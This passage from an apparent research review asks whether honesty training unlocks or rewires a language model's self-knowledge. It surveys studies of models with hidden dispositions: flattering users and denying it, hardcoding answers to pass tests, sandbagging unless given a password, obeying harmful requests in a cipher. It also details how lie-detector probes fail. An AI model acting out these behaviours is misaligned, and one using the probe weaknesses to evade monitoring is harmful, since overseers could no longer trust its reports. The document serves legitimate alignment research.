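Larger models also did better when given adapters trained on the same data. Correct reports of new dispositions rose from 37.7 percent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent for the 14-billion version. Without an adapter, every size stayed below 10 percent. Larger models may have more self-knowledge to unlock, or they may simply be better at learning a new task from the same examples, and the uniformly low rates without an adapter are compatible with both explanations.

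Another experiment is harder to explain as learning a new task. Shenoy and colleagues made all their training copies from an AuditBench model that already had a hidden disposition. Every copy therefore had that disposition, but the correct answers in the training never mentioned it. If anything, the adapter was learning to leave it out. When they attached the adapter to the AuditBench model itself, the model reported its hidden disposition in 8 percent of replies in one case and 10 percent in another. One of these models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and the other wrote code that passed tests by hardcoding the answers. Neither had ever reported its disposition without the adapter.

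When the researchers instead added the disposition after training the adapter, the rates were 22 and 26 percent. These lower rates are still impressive given how the adapter was trained, but they need a control. The grading instructions accept any report that identifies the same general kind of behaviour, and Shenoy and colleagues don't report how often the adapter attributes these two behaviours to models that lack them.

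The adapters also gave useful reports on a behaviour quite unlike any in their training. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English. Another language model condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses. The guesses included the loss of refusals in 57.8 percent of attempts (five per model), and at least once for seven of the nine models.

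### What the model represents without the adapter

The closest thing in this work to a reading of the model's activations before honesty training comes from the logit lens. This technique takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into next-token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer's activation, to show which tokens that activation makes most likely.

Shenoy and colleagues used the logit lens to study one disposition, in which the model adds a caution label to every sentence, listing imaginary hazards and protective gear. They compiled about 1,650 related tokens and measured how highly the lens ranked them at each layer and token position. Without the introspection adapter, these tokens ranked highly in some layers, both while the model read the question and while it wrote its answer. They dropped in rank before the last layers, and the model didn't mention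 caution labels. With a small adapter at layer 20, the tokens ranked higher, appeared at more positions and in one case still ranked highly at the top layer, where they could affect what the model wrote.

This is the pattern the unlocking account predicts, but it comes from one disposition in one model. The description of the experiment also calls the model without the introspection adapter "the base model (Qwen3-14B)" and doesn't state whether the adapter for caution labels was attached. If it wasn't, the readings aren't evidence about a learned disposition. Even if it was, the experiment needs a comparison with an ordinary Qwen3-14B, because one of the positions with a strong signal was the word "ensuring" in the model's answer, and almost any assistant might represent safety words internally after writing that.

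*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* offers broader evidence by comparing introspection adapters with probes fitted to the activations of fine-tuned models, using the same questions about safety. On new models, probes averaged 48.5 points and standard adapters 51.9. The probes led by 54.1 to 49.4 on new kinds of harmful request, and by 36.8 to 35.3 when both the models and the kinds of request were new. So a classifier could extract about as much from the activations as the adapters could put into words. The study gives overall scores but does not show whether the probes and the adapters were right about the same cases.

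### Does a small change show that the knowledge was there?

A small adapter makes the model that flatters people and denies it admit to flattery. The model may have already represented "I flatter people" as a fact about itself, and the adapter connected that fact to its answers. But the adapter could instead have taught it a general method. When asked about its habits, the model might begin to form the kind of reply it usually gives, and then name what is distinctive about it. In that case, the model was already disposed to flatter people before the adapter was trained, but gained the self-knowledge only through that training.

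The argument from the bias vector doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It shows that the content of each report comes from the model with the disposition, which is hardly in doubt for a model that reliably flatters. A general method for turning habits into descriptions could also be small, and it would work on many models.

The trick explains some of the failures better. Goel and colleagues tried to train an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It got 0 of 100 right with each of the five models they tested, no better than chance. They suggest that a model can name a hidden topic just by setting off a version of its own behaviour, but would have to run a detector backwards to name the code. A program can likewise check a password against a scrambled copy without containing the password in readable form. Similarly, with the adapter attached, the cipher models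 mentioned that they no longer refused requests but never mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in users' messages during training.

If a model represented "I talk about basketball when I see this code" as a fact about itself, we would expect it to be able to report the code too. But random digits may be an unusually hard test, and people can know that they get irritable without knowing what causes it.

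A small change to the weights can also have large effects. In the experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues, one rank-1 adapter in a single layer was enough to give the model both a preference for risk that it did not have before and the ability to report it. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes another rank-1 adapter that recovered 73 to 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, with about 0.03 percent as many trainable weights.

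A defender of the unlocking account would probably be right to reply that those models already had the concept of risk and most of the skills needed for reasoning, and that the adapters only brought them out. But if "already there" covers everything a small adapter can get a model to do, we learn little about self-knowledge by describing it that way.

There is better evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* followed a model while it learned to answer in French whenever it saw a trigger. At five points, the researchers trained a new reporting adapter using the same method. When the model had barely learned the behaviour, at most 8 percent of the questions produced a correct report in at least one of five attempts. Once it had mostly learned the behaviour, the figure was above 50 percent. The training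 data were the same throughout, so the reports were not just a summary of the data. This rules out one way honesty training could produce an empty confession, but it leaves open whether the model represented the behaviour as its own before the reporting adapter was trained.

### False reports

The same study tested the introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues on seven behaviours, and the results varied widely. For a model that mixes French phrases into English replies, the adapter produced a correct report at least once in five attempts at every question, but it never did so for a model that switches to French entirely. It also succeeded completely with a model that formats answers like a computer terminal, and failed almost completely with one that phrases everything as a request for cooperation. The two behaviours it reported successfully were probably in its training data, although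 the researchers couldn't confirm this.

Inserting French phrases and switching to French are similar habits, so they should not produce opposite results if the adapter gave models general access to their own dispositions. The results also depended on the training method. When the researchers installed the French-phrase habit with different adapter settings, the introspection adapter went from near-perfect results to almost none. The researchers' own reporting adapter still worked about as well as before, so the information was still available.

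In the two cases where the introspection adapter did worst, at least 99 percent of replies confidently described a behaviour other than the model's real one. Over the whole test, which included a model with no hidden behaviour, 59 percent of all replies were false reports, compared with 29 percent for the researchers' own adapter.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that when they attach their adapter to a model without any of the dispositions, the model tends to claim ones from the adapter's training data. This is worst with the original model M. Even partly correct reports can borrow from the training data. The two models that deliberately underperform on tests often claimed to do so only when a password was missing, as the models in the training data did. Including harmless personas in the training data, such as a safety-minded medical expert, reduced reports of harmful dispositions in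 one part of AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 percent.

False reports don't refute the unlocking account, since a method can bring out real knowledge and also produce false reports. But they mean that a confession can't safely be treated as unlocked knowledge just because an adapter produced it. Shenoy and colleagues describe their method as surfacing latent self-knowledge, but they do not claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense, in which a model has access to facts about itself that can't be worked out from its training data. Testing for that would require giving another model the same training examples and seeing whether it could describe the first model just as well.

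## The view that honesty training changes both report and representation

Honesty training can make a model admit to flattery it previously denied. It does this by changing the model's weights, which the model uses both to compute its activations and to write its answer. According to the rewiring account, this is enough to explain why a probe and a confession agree after training, because the same update changed both the activations that the probe measures and the model's answer.

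### How one update can change both

Suppose a model flatters people but doesn't represent itself as a flatterer. Honesty training raises the probability that it answers "I tend to flatter people" when someone asks about its habits. Training may change an earlier layer as well as the last layers, where the model chooses its words. Such a question would then add a component to the activations along a direction u, and later layers would turn that component into the admission. A researcher who fits a new probe to the trained model will probably find u, because it separates the models that confess from the others very well, even though training put that component there.

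Honesty training can also correct a frozen probe's ranking of models, even though the probe's weights stay the same. If training shifts a model's representation by a along the direction u, the probe's score before the sigmoid changes by a(w·u), where w is the probe's weight vector. Suppose the probe originally gave the flattering model −0.3 and an ordinary model 0.1, which is the wrong order. If honesty training adds a = 2 to the flattering model only, and w·u is 0.5, the flattering model's score rises to 0.7 and the ordinary model's stays at 0.1. This is more likely if the probe originally responded to language about flattery, since the confession consists of such language.

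Training also supplies the wording of self-reports. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces the source of statements about being conscious in two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose for later training. Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence of a state only if it is about the model making it and depends on the state it reports. Trained denials and trained affirmations both fail this test.

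These results concern consciousness, which is much harder to check than flattery, and models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. A defender of the unlocking account could accept them and keep the account, because people learn the word "irritable" from others and then use it correctly about themselves. The important question is whether the model would have answered differently if it didn't flatter people, and the origin of its vocabulary doesn't settle that.

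### Which readings are at risk

The rewiring account therefore gives reason to doubt every probe reading of the trained model, whether the probe is refitted or frozen. Comparison with a control copy doesn't remove the doubt about a frozen probe, because it can't show whether the additional movement after honesty training revealed existing self-knowledge or created it.

This view gives no reason to doubt probe scores recorded before honesty training began, but it still raises an objection about the confession. The trained model may have learned a new way to reach the same answer, such as a general method of naming what is distinctive about its usual replies. The earlier scores and the later confession would then agree because both are correct, even though the model had never withheld anything.

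A probe reading taken before honesty training can also go out of date. If the training happens to make the model flatter people less, a reading that was correct before training will no longer describe the model, and a confession that agrees with it will also be wrong.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing. Before training, the estimates the models stated in words had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After the researchers trained an adapter together with a linear probe on the model's final activations, the probe's predictions had an average correlation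 of 0.73 with accuracy.

Yax and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures differ in format as well as training, because one comes from a written estimate and the other from a probe. Part of the improvement could come from reading the activations instead of asking the model. A probe fitted to the untrained models would have helped separate these effects.

The more useful result concerns what the trained models were tracking. The researchers compared the predictions with two properties of the original model's answers. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probabilities on one option, whether or not that option was correct. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M,

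consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M)

For example, if a model assigns 97 percent probability to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three, including the correct one, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is about 0.88.

On medical questions from new topics, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were far too high for many questions the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. But models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency on questions about science or medicine.

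Early in the science and medical training runs, the predictions tracked consistency on both familiar and new topics. Later, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on new topics.

We would expect this later learning if the rewiring account were right. The training labels recorded how well the model did on each question, and the model learned its own track record from them, much as an outsider could have. A probe on the trained model then detected what the model had learned.

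But the unlocking side has a good reply. Consistency is a property of the model's own answers, and the ability to report it carried over to topics on which the model had seen no labels. Yax and colleagues describe this ability as a form of first-person self-monitoring. They also retrained everything with the probe in a middle layer, in case the final activations only reflected the answer probabilities. The models still tracked consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

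The labels measured how often the model was right, but the training generalised to reporting how settled the model's answer was. If this training unlocked an existing internal signal, it was a different signal from the one the training targeted. A model trained to confess to flattery might similarly draw on a real internal signal, such as how warm its reply will be, that only partly matches its disposition to flatter.

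### When the behaviour changes too

Training a model to describe its own behaviour can change that behaviour, because both the behaviour and the description depend on the same weights. *Strangers to Themselves* fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, then measured the behaviour again. One test measured the gap between a model's answers to two versions of the same kind of question. The table gives correlations between predicted and measured gaps over 40 categories left out of training. The last column shows how much the model's own gap changed.

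| Model | Before training, own behaviour | After training, new behaviour | After training, old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Llama changed the most. Its training labels described its old behaviour, yet its predictions fitted its new behaviour better. A perfect record of the starting model would have correlated at only 0.74 with what Llama later said about itself, compared with 0.93 for a fresh measurement. This pattern would be expected under the rewiring account, although here it appears in behaviour instead of activations. After training, Qwen instead described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

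Some of the apparent gains in self-knowledge came from models behaving more like other models. On DiscrimEval, which tests whether a model's decisions depend on people's demographic details, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.218. But the average behaviour of other models, which involves no self-report, also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.126. Only the remaining 0.092 could reflect anything specific to Llama. The equivalent figure for Gemma was 0.289.

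Proponents of the unlocking view can reply that DeepSeek's predictions of its own behaviour improved enormously while the behaviour hardly changed. So training can improve a self-report without much changing the disposition. Training may still have changed how the model represents the disposition, but *Strangers to Themselves* did not measure activations, so it can't show whether this happened.

Another experiment in the paper tested whether training on one kind of self-prediction helps with another. Training Llama to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, raised its accuracy on new categories from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. Its descriptions of how it behaves across many situations barely improved, from an average correlation of 0.18 to 0.19.

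*Strangers to Themselves* proposes this explanation as a hypothesis. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the reply it is about to write, so training only has to connect that information to a report. A tendency across many situations exists only in how the weights respond to all the prompts, not in the activations for any one of them, so training can only add a memorised fact about how often the model does something.

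If this is right, the unlocking account could hold for confessions to single acts and the rewiring account for confessions to dispositions. The introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues is an obvious difficulty, because it got models to report dispositions that were absent from the adapter's own training, which memorised facts can't explain. A direct test would be to fit a linear probe to a model's activations while it answers questions and see whether the probe can predict how often the model behaves in a given way overall. *Strangers to Themselves* proposes this test but leaves it to future work.

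### Training on first-person statements

Written confessions are first-person statements, and training on first-person statements can have effects well beyond their content. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used six beliefs from cognitive behavioural therapy: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who held that belief. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions. The researchers then trained a separate adapter on each set, using ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

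They tested the models on situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. They based the main result on kinds of questions absent from training, such as how the model would cope with a problem or why it thought something had happened. Before training, a belief accounted for a sixth of the choices on average. Afterwards, the trained belief accounted for 31 to 41 percent, depending on the model.

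Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect. The shift was also more specific than a general move towards gloom or cheerfulness. Among choices with the same tone as the trained belief, negative or positive, about half were the trained belief itself, compared with the one third expected by chance.

The training also changed how often models answered "I don't know". On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable gave that answer 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. When the researchers removed the "I don't know" option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right.

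Honesty training could conceivably work in the same way. A model trained on a few hundred examples of an assistant admitting to manipulating users might come to represent itself as a manipulative assistant, and perhaps act like one. A probe's results on the trained model would then match its confession, and both would be accurate for that model, but neither would show what the model was like before the training.

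Two results in the same study support the unlocking side. When Wu and colleagues gave the models a belief in a prompt, with no training, the most effective prompts shifted choices by 6.7 to 21.4 points. For each belief, they also measured how training had changed the model's activations, and added the direction of that change to the untrained model. In the best cases, this produced 30 to 60 percent of the shift that training produced. So the models could already represent these beliefs and act on them.

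However, a model that can play someone who feels incapable does not necessarily represent itself as incapable. Before training, no single belief dominated the models' choices, and which belief did so in a given case often depended on the instructions. Training turned an available belief into the model's usual one, which looks more like a change in how the model represents itself than the release of a belief it already held.

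These results apply only indirectly to confessions. The models chose between ready-made replies and were trained with instructions to answer as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With ordinary assistant instructions, or none, the shift fell to between 44 and 88 percent of its original size.

### False confessions and confessions learned from another model

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used distillation to uncover what a model conceals. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's replies. The teachers were 14 AuditBench models with hidden dispositions, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each student started as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and was trained on a teacher's replies to everyday requests. Under a prompt that forbids the model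 to deny having a goal, the teachers confessed in 22 percent of replies on average, while the students confessed in 65 percent, measured at the point in training when each student confessed most.

The researchers also trained a control student on the replies of a model with no hidden disposition. Under the same prompt, it made a specific but false confession that its goal was to replicate itself and accumulate data, even if this made its answers less accurate, and that it wanted to become indispensable to its developer. The researchers then checked the control student's replies against the 14 real dispositions. Self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment each matched up to 16.5 percent of replies, while the other 12 each matched at most 1.5 percent.

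Prasanna and colleagues mostly blame the prompt, because Llama already made claims matching these two dispositions in 9 and 6.5 percent of replies before distillation. This helps the unlocking side, because a fault in the questioning is easier to fix than a fault in the training. The rise to 16.5 percent may also overstate the effect of training, because it is the difference between a single measurement and the highest of 35. Introspection adapters produce many false reports, so they are a clearer case of training that leads to false confessions.

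Detail in a confession is a poor sign that it is true. Prasanna and colleagues gave another language model 50 of the control student's answers and asked it to name the hidden disposition or say that there was none. It correctly said there was none in 18 percent of attempts. For Llama without any distillation, the figure was 8 percent under this prompt and about half under two gentler ones.

The students' true confessions are just as relevant to the rewiring account. Llama did not have these dispositions before distillation, so the students had nothing to unlock. One teacher grew peppier as a conversation went on. Its student was trained only on single replies, which can't show this change, yet it described the disposition in more than 80 percent of its answers. Removing the replies that openly displayed a disposition did not significantly change how often students confessed. The relationship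 between the models mattered much more. Students built from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B learned from the same data but confessed in only 18 percent of replies.

Prasanna and colleagues also read the teachers' activations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description. They began the teacher's reply with text expressing worry about revealing its secret goal, then counted how often the description of the next activation mentioned the real disposition. Across the 14 dispositions, more frequent mentions went with more confession by the student later, with a correlation between 0.60 and 0.89 depending on the prompt.

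A reading of one model's activations can predict another model's later confessions, even though the second model learned about the disposition entirely through training. A match between an early reading and a late confession therefore doesn't show that the confessing model knew about the disposition all along, so the rewiring account's remaining objection is more than a theoretical possibility.

Proponents of the unlocking view can reply that the knowledge must have come from a source, and the teacher seems to have had it. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with AuditBench models trained by a different method not to admit their dispositions. Descriptions of these new teachers' activations mentioned the disposition only 5 to 6 percent of the time, compared with 32 to 41 percent for the original teachers, and the new teachers' students confessed in 7 percent of replies. The researchers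 think the new teachers had less access to their own dispositions, but these teachers may instead have learned to conceal them more thoroughly. The activations' contribution is hard to isolate with only 14 dispositions, because how often a teacher displayed its disposition in the training replies also predicted its student's confessions, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.86.

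## The view that the probe never read self-knowledge

A third view rejects an assumption shared by the unlocking and rewiring accounts, that the early probe reading is evidence about how the model represented its own disposition. A flattery probe might reach an AUROC of 0.95 because the flattering replies are gushing, or because the users in those conversations beg for praise. The probe would then be accurate, but we couldn't infer from it whether the model represented "I flatter people" as a fact about itself. We would therefore have no evidence of early self-knowledge that honesty training could have unlocked or rewired.

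### Memorised labels and control tasks

A probe will use anything in the activations that helps it predict its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for one shortcut, memorisation. Their probes identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

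selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it did almost as well on the random ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

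The check can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest accuracy may just be picking the one where individual words are easiest to recognise.

Suppose a researcher has 30 models, half of which flatter users, and takes 100 activations from each. She tosses a coin for each model and gives all its activations the resulting label. If a probe fitted to these random labels scores 0.95 on further activations from the same models, it has learned to recognise the models. A probe that scores 0.97 on the real labels could be doing the same. Recognising the models can't raise its score if she tests it on new ones.

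Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched, or copied, into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by only telling early from late. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher could likewise shuffle flattery labels among replies to the same request.

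A probe's high control score can come from information already in the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look unselective, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain the information a random task needs. Activations encode which word is present, and the random tag depends only on the word.

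For the third view, the more serious limitation is that these controls can miss a probe's reliance on a cue that accompanies the disposition. Activations encode warm wording, and flatterers the probe has never seen will use it too, so a probe that detects warm wording instead of flattery could still be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property. That inference is too strong when another property nearly always accompanies the target.

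### Lie detectors under role-play

Testing whether a probe follows such a cue requires cases where either the cue or the target is present without the other. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built such cases for eight earlier probes meant to detect falsehood or deception. They had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the character.

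Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed "You are a helpful assistant," so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the prompts. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, and several probes fell below chance.

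They also set truth against three suspected cues:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so that another wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.
- For the character's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- For compliance, the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

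The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes and for a new one that the researchers designed to avoid these cues.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
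| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 for compliance means the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful. Only one of the earlier probes scored above 0.5 on this test, and it scored 0.196 on the original comparison with separate prompts.

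The first probe in the table uses the recipe that worked well on Anthropic's sleeper agents. It may have detected something important in those models, but these results make it hard to say what. The second probe, from Cooney and colleagues, is closer to a confession because it reads the activation at the model's answer when someone asks whether it lied. Even this probe failed when both answers followed the same character prompt.

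The definition of a lie can't fully explain why the probe failed on the flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the ordinary assistant believes, so a probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by definition, and a defender might say it was right to classify the flat-earther's answers as sincere. But when a character privately believed something false, the "Did you lie?" probe tracked the truth almost perfectly instead of the character's belief.

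The new probe answers the third view better. Its training data includes questions that the model must answer wrongly, labelled by what is true, so truth and compliance no longer go together. On all three models, it scored at least 0.900 in both comparisons involving characters. Its perfect scores on the other tests are less impressive, because the researchers designed its training data with those cues in mind. There are probably more cues to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three cue tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

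### Lies on request

Researchers often get labelled lies by telling a model to lie, and a probe trained on these lies may learn to detect the instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with lies that Llama 3.1 70B told when a scenario only gave it a reason to deceive. Another model judged which of the uninstructed replies were deceptive.

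Probes trained on uninstructed lies achieved an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies achieved at best 0.918 on uninstructed ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed lies. The gap was much larger when the probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed lies identified only 16.4 percent of uninstructed fabrications, while those trained on uninstructed lies identified every instructed one. Models flatter without being asked to, so a probe for flattery should preferably be trained on models that do so.

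Luikham's probes worked on the tokens of the reply, but at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe for uninstructed lies scored only 0.604. Most of what these probes detected therefore appeared while the model was writing the lie, so they could have been responding to the text of the lie.

### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can also read the right information without detecting the model's knowledge, because the model may not use that information.

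In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, about places and things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated these questions from ones about real things with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The model still made up an answer about 70 percent of the time. When they added the average difference between the two sets of activations, which also separated the two kinds of question perfectly, the model refused less often. Pushing along a different detection direction, chosen from typical opening words, reduced made-up answers only to about 40 percent.

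For a simpler behaviour, a single direction could be used for both detection and control. Gemma wraps data in a code block when asked for JSON. The direction separated wrapped replies from plain ones, and adding it removed the wrapping every time. But the researchers built it from the output weights for the two possible opening tokens, so its influence on the output is not very surprising.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed information instead of adding it. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly when judging whether statements were true. A truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing the whole direction changed the model's answer for 18.1 percent of statements. The model was therefore using part of what the probe read, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

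They then used a sparse autoencoder to find out which part. If w is the probe's direction, and feature i has the value fᵢ and direction vᵢ, then apart from a constant,

w·h ≈ f₁(w·v₁) + f₂(w·v₂) + … + fₘ(w·vₘ)

A feature with a large w·vᵢ, positive or negative, is closely aligned with the probe. The researchers removed 16 features at a time by subtracting each fᵢvᵢ from the activation. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6.8 percent of answers, compared with 0.7 percent for 16 random features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both alignment and estimated influence on the answer changed 12.1 percent. However, removing the most aligned features moved the probe's score about three times as far as removing this more influential set.

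Alignment was a poor guide partly because it does not measure how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6 percent of answers. So the probe helped locate information that the model uses, but its weights alone were not enough to find it.

The changes didn't make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, removing the more influential set of features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent. These features seem to have pushed the model towards saying "true". A direction can affect an answer this way without encoding any knowledge that the answer is a lie.

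### Is unused information a problem for the unlocking account?

On the unlocking account, some information goes unused until honesty training, so the objection has to be limited to information that affects nothing the model does or says. It is hard to see why we should call such information the model's knowledge.

Showing that a model doesn't use some information is also difficult. Galeone and colleagues found two directions, nearly at right angles to each other, that each separated real from invented things almost perfectly. If one has no effect, the model may still be using the other. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the detection direction was also nearly at right angles to the direction for refusing, but the model still refused to answer the questions about invented things. Some information about what was real must have reached its output by another route.

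A small change can also make unused information useful. The researchers rotated Gemma's detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and added the result to the activations for every prompt. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible-sounding ones, while the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. The added vector was the same for every prompt, as with the bias vector that Shenoy and colleagues trained, so the distinction between real and invented things came from the model. But the experiment involved knowledge of the world rather than self-knowledge, and the model had 2 billion parameters.

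Activations can also steer a model where a probe reads little from them, so a weak probe reading is poor evidence that an activation has no influence on what follows. In Luikham's experiment, the best directions for making the model deceive came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could hardly detect uninstructed lies. Adding the direction from uninstructed lies raised the average fabrication score on uninstructed prompts from 6.2 to 45.9 out of 100.

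### What sparse-autoencoder features can and can't add

Labels are also a problem for sparse-autoencoder features, because someone has to decide what each feature means. A researcher might label a feature "flattery" because it is active on flattering passages. That feature may be active when the model flatters a user, when a user flatters the model, and when the model summarises an essay on flattery. None of this requires the model to represent flattery as its own habit. Similarly, a feature for deceit could be active because the model is lying or because the conversation is about lying.

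Choosing a feature can also reintroduce labels. A researcher who searches thousands of features for the one that best separates flattering models from others is fitting a very simple probe, and the feature she finds may track the same cues.

Evaluations give little reason to expect features to do better than ordinary probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared the two on Gemma 2 27B and found that they detected deception about equally well. It also tested ordinary probes on Mistral Small 3.1, using four kinds of lie absent from the training data. At the deeper of two layers, a logistic-regression probe scored 0.84 on lies that included a model claiming to be human. When models denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the probe scored 0.13, so it usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive. A probe fitted to half of these denial cases and tested on the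 other half scored 0.95. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the replies, but the probe trained on the original data had learned something else.

Tiwari and colleagues summarise earlier evaluations that point to the same conclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve on other probing methods. Ma and colleagues found that features chosen to represent reasoning often responded to words associated with reasoning.

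A feature can have a clear meaning but no visible effect. Galeone and colleagues found one that was active for 88 percent of invented things and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 didn't make Gemma refuse more often.

Sparse autoencoders lose information too. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the rebuilt activations had a normalised squared error of 0.21. If part of a disposition's signal lies in what the autoencoder fails to rebuild, no feature will show that part. Features may still help researchers decide what to look for, because they can point to a behaviour that nobody thought to label.

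### Evidence that probes can detect more than wording

Hollinsworth and colleagues give the best reply to the claim that probes only detect surface cues. They distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something in the conversation, from introspective falsehoods, which can only be identified by someone who knows what the model believes. They trained their probes on contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts, but the probes also detected introspective falsehoods.

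In one test, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a hint pointing to a different answer and removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. For most of the larger models, their most powerful probe detected almost perfectly whether the model had abandoned its belief. Another test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

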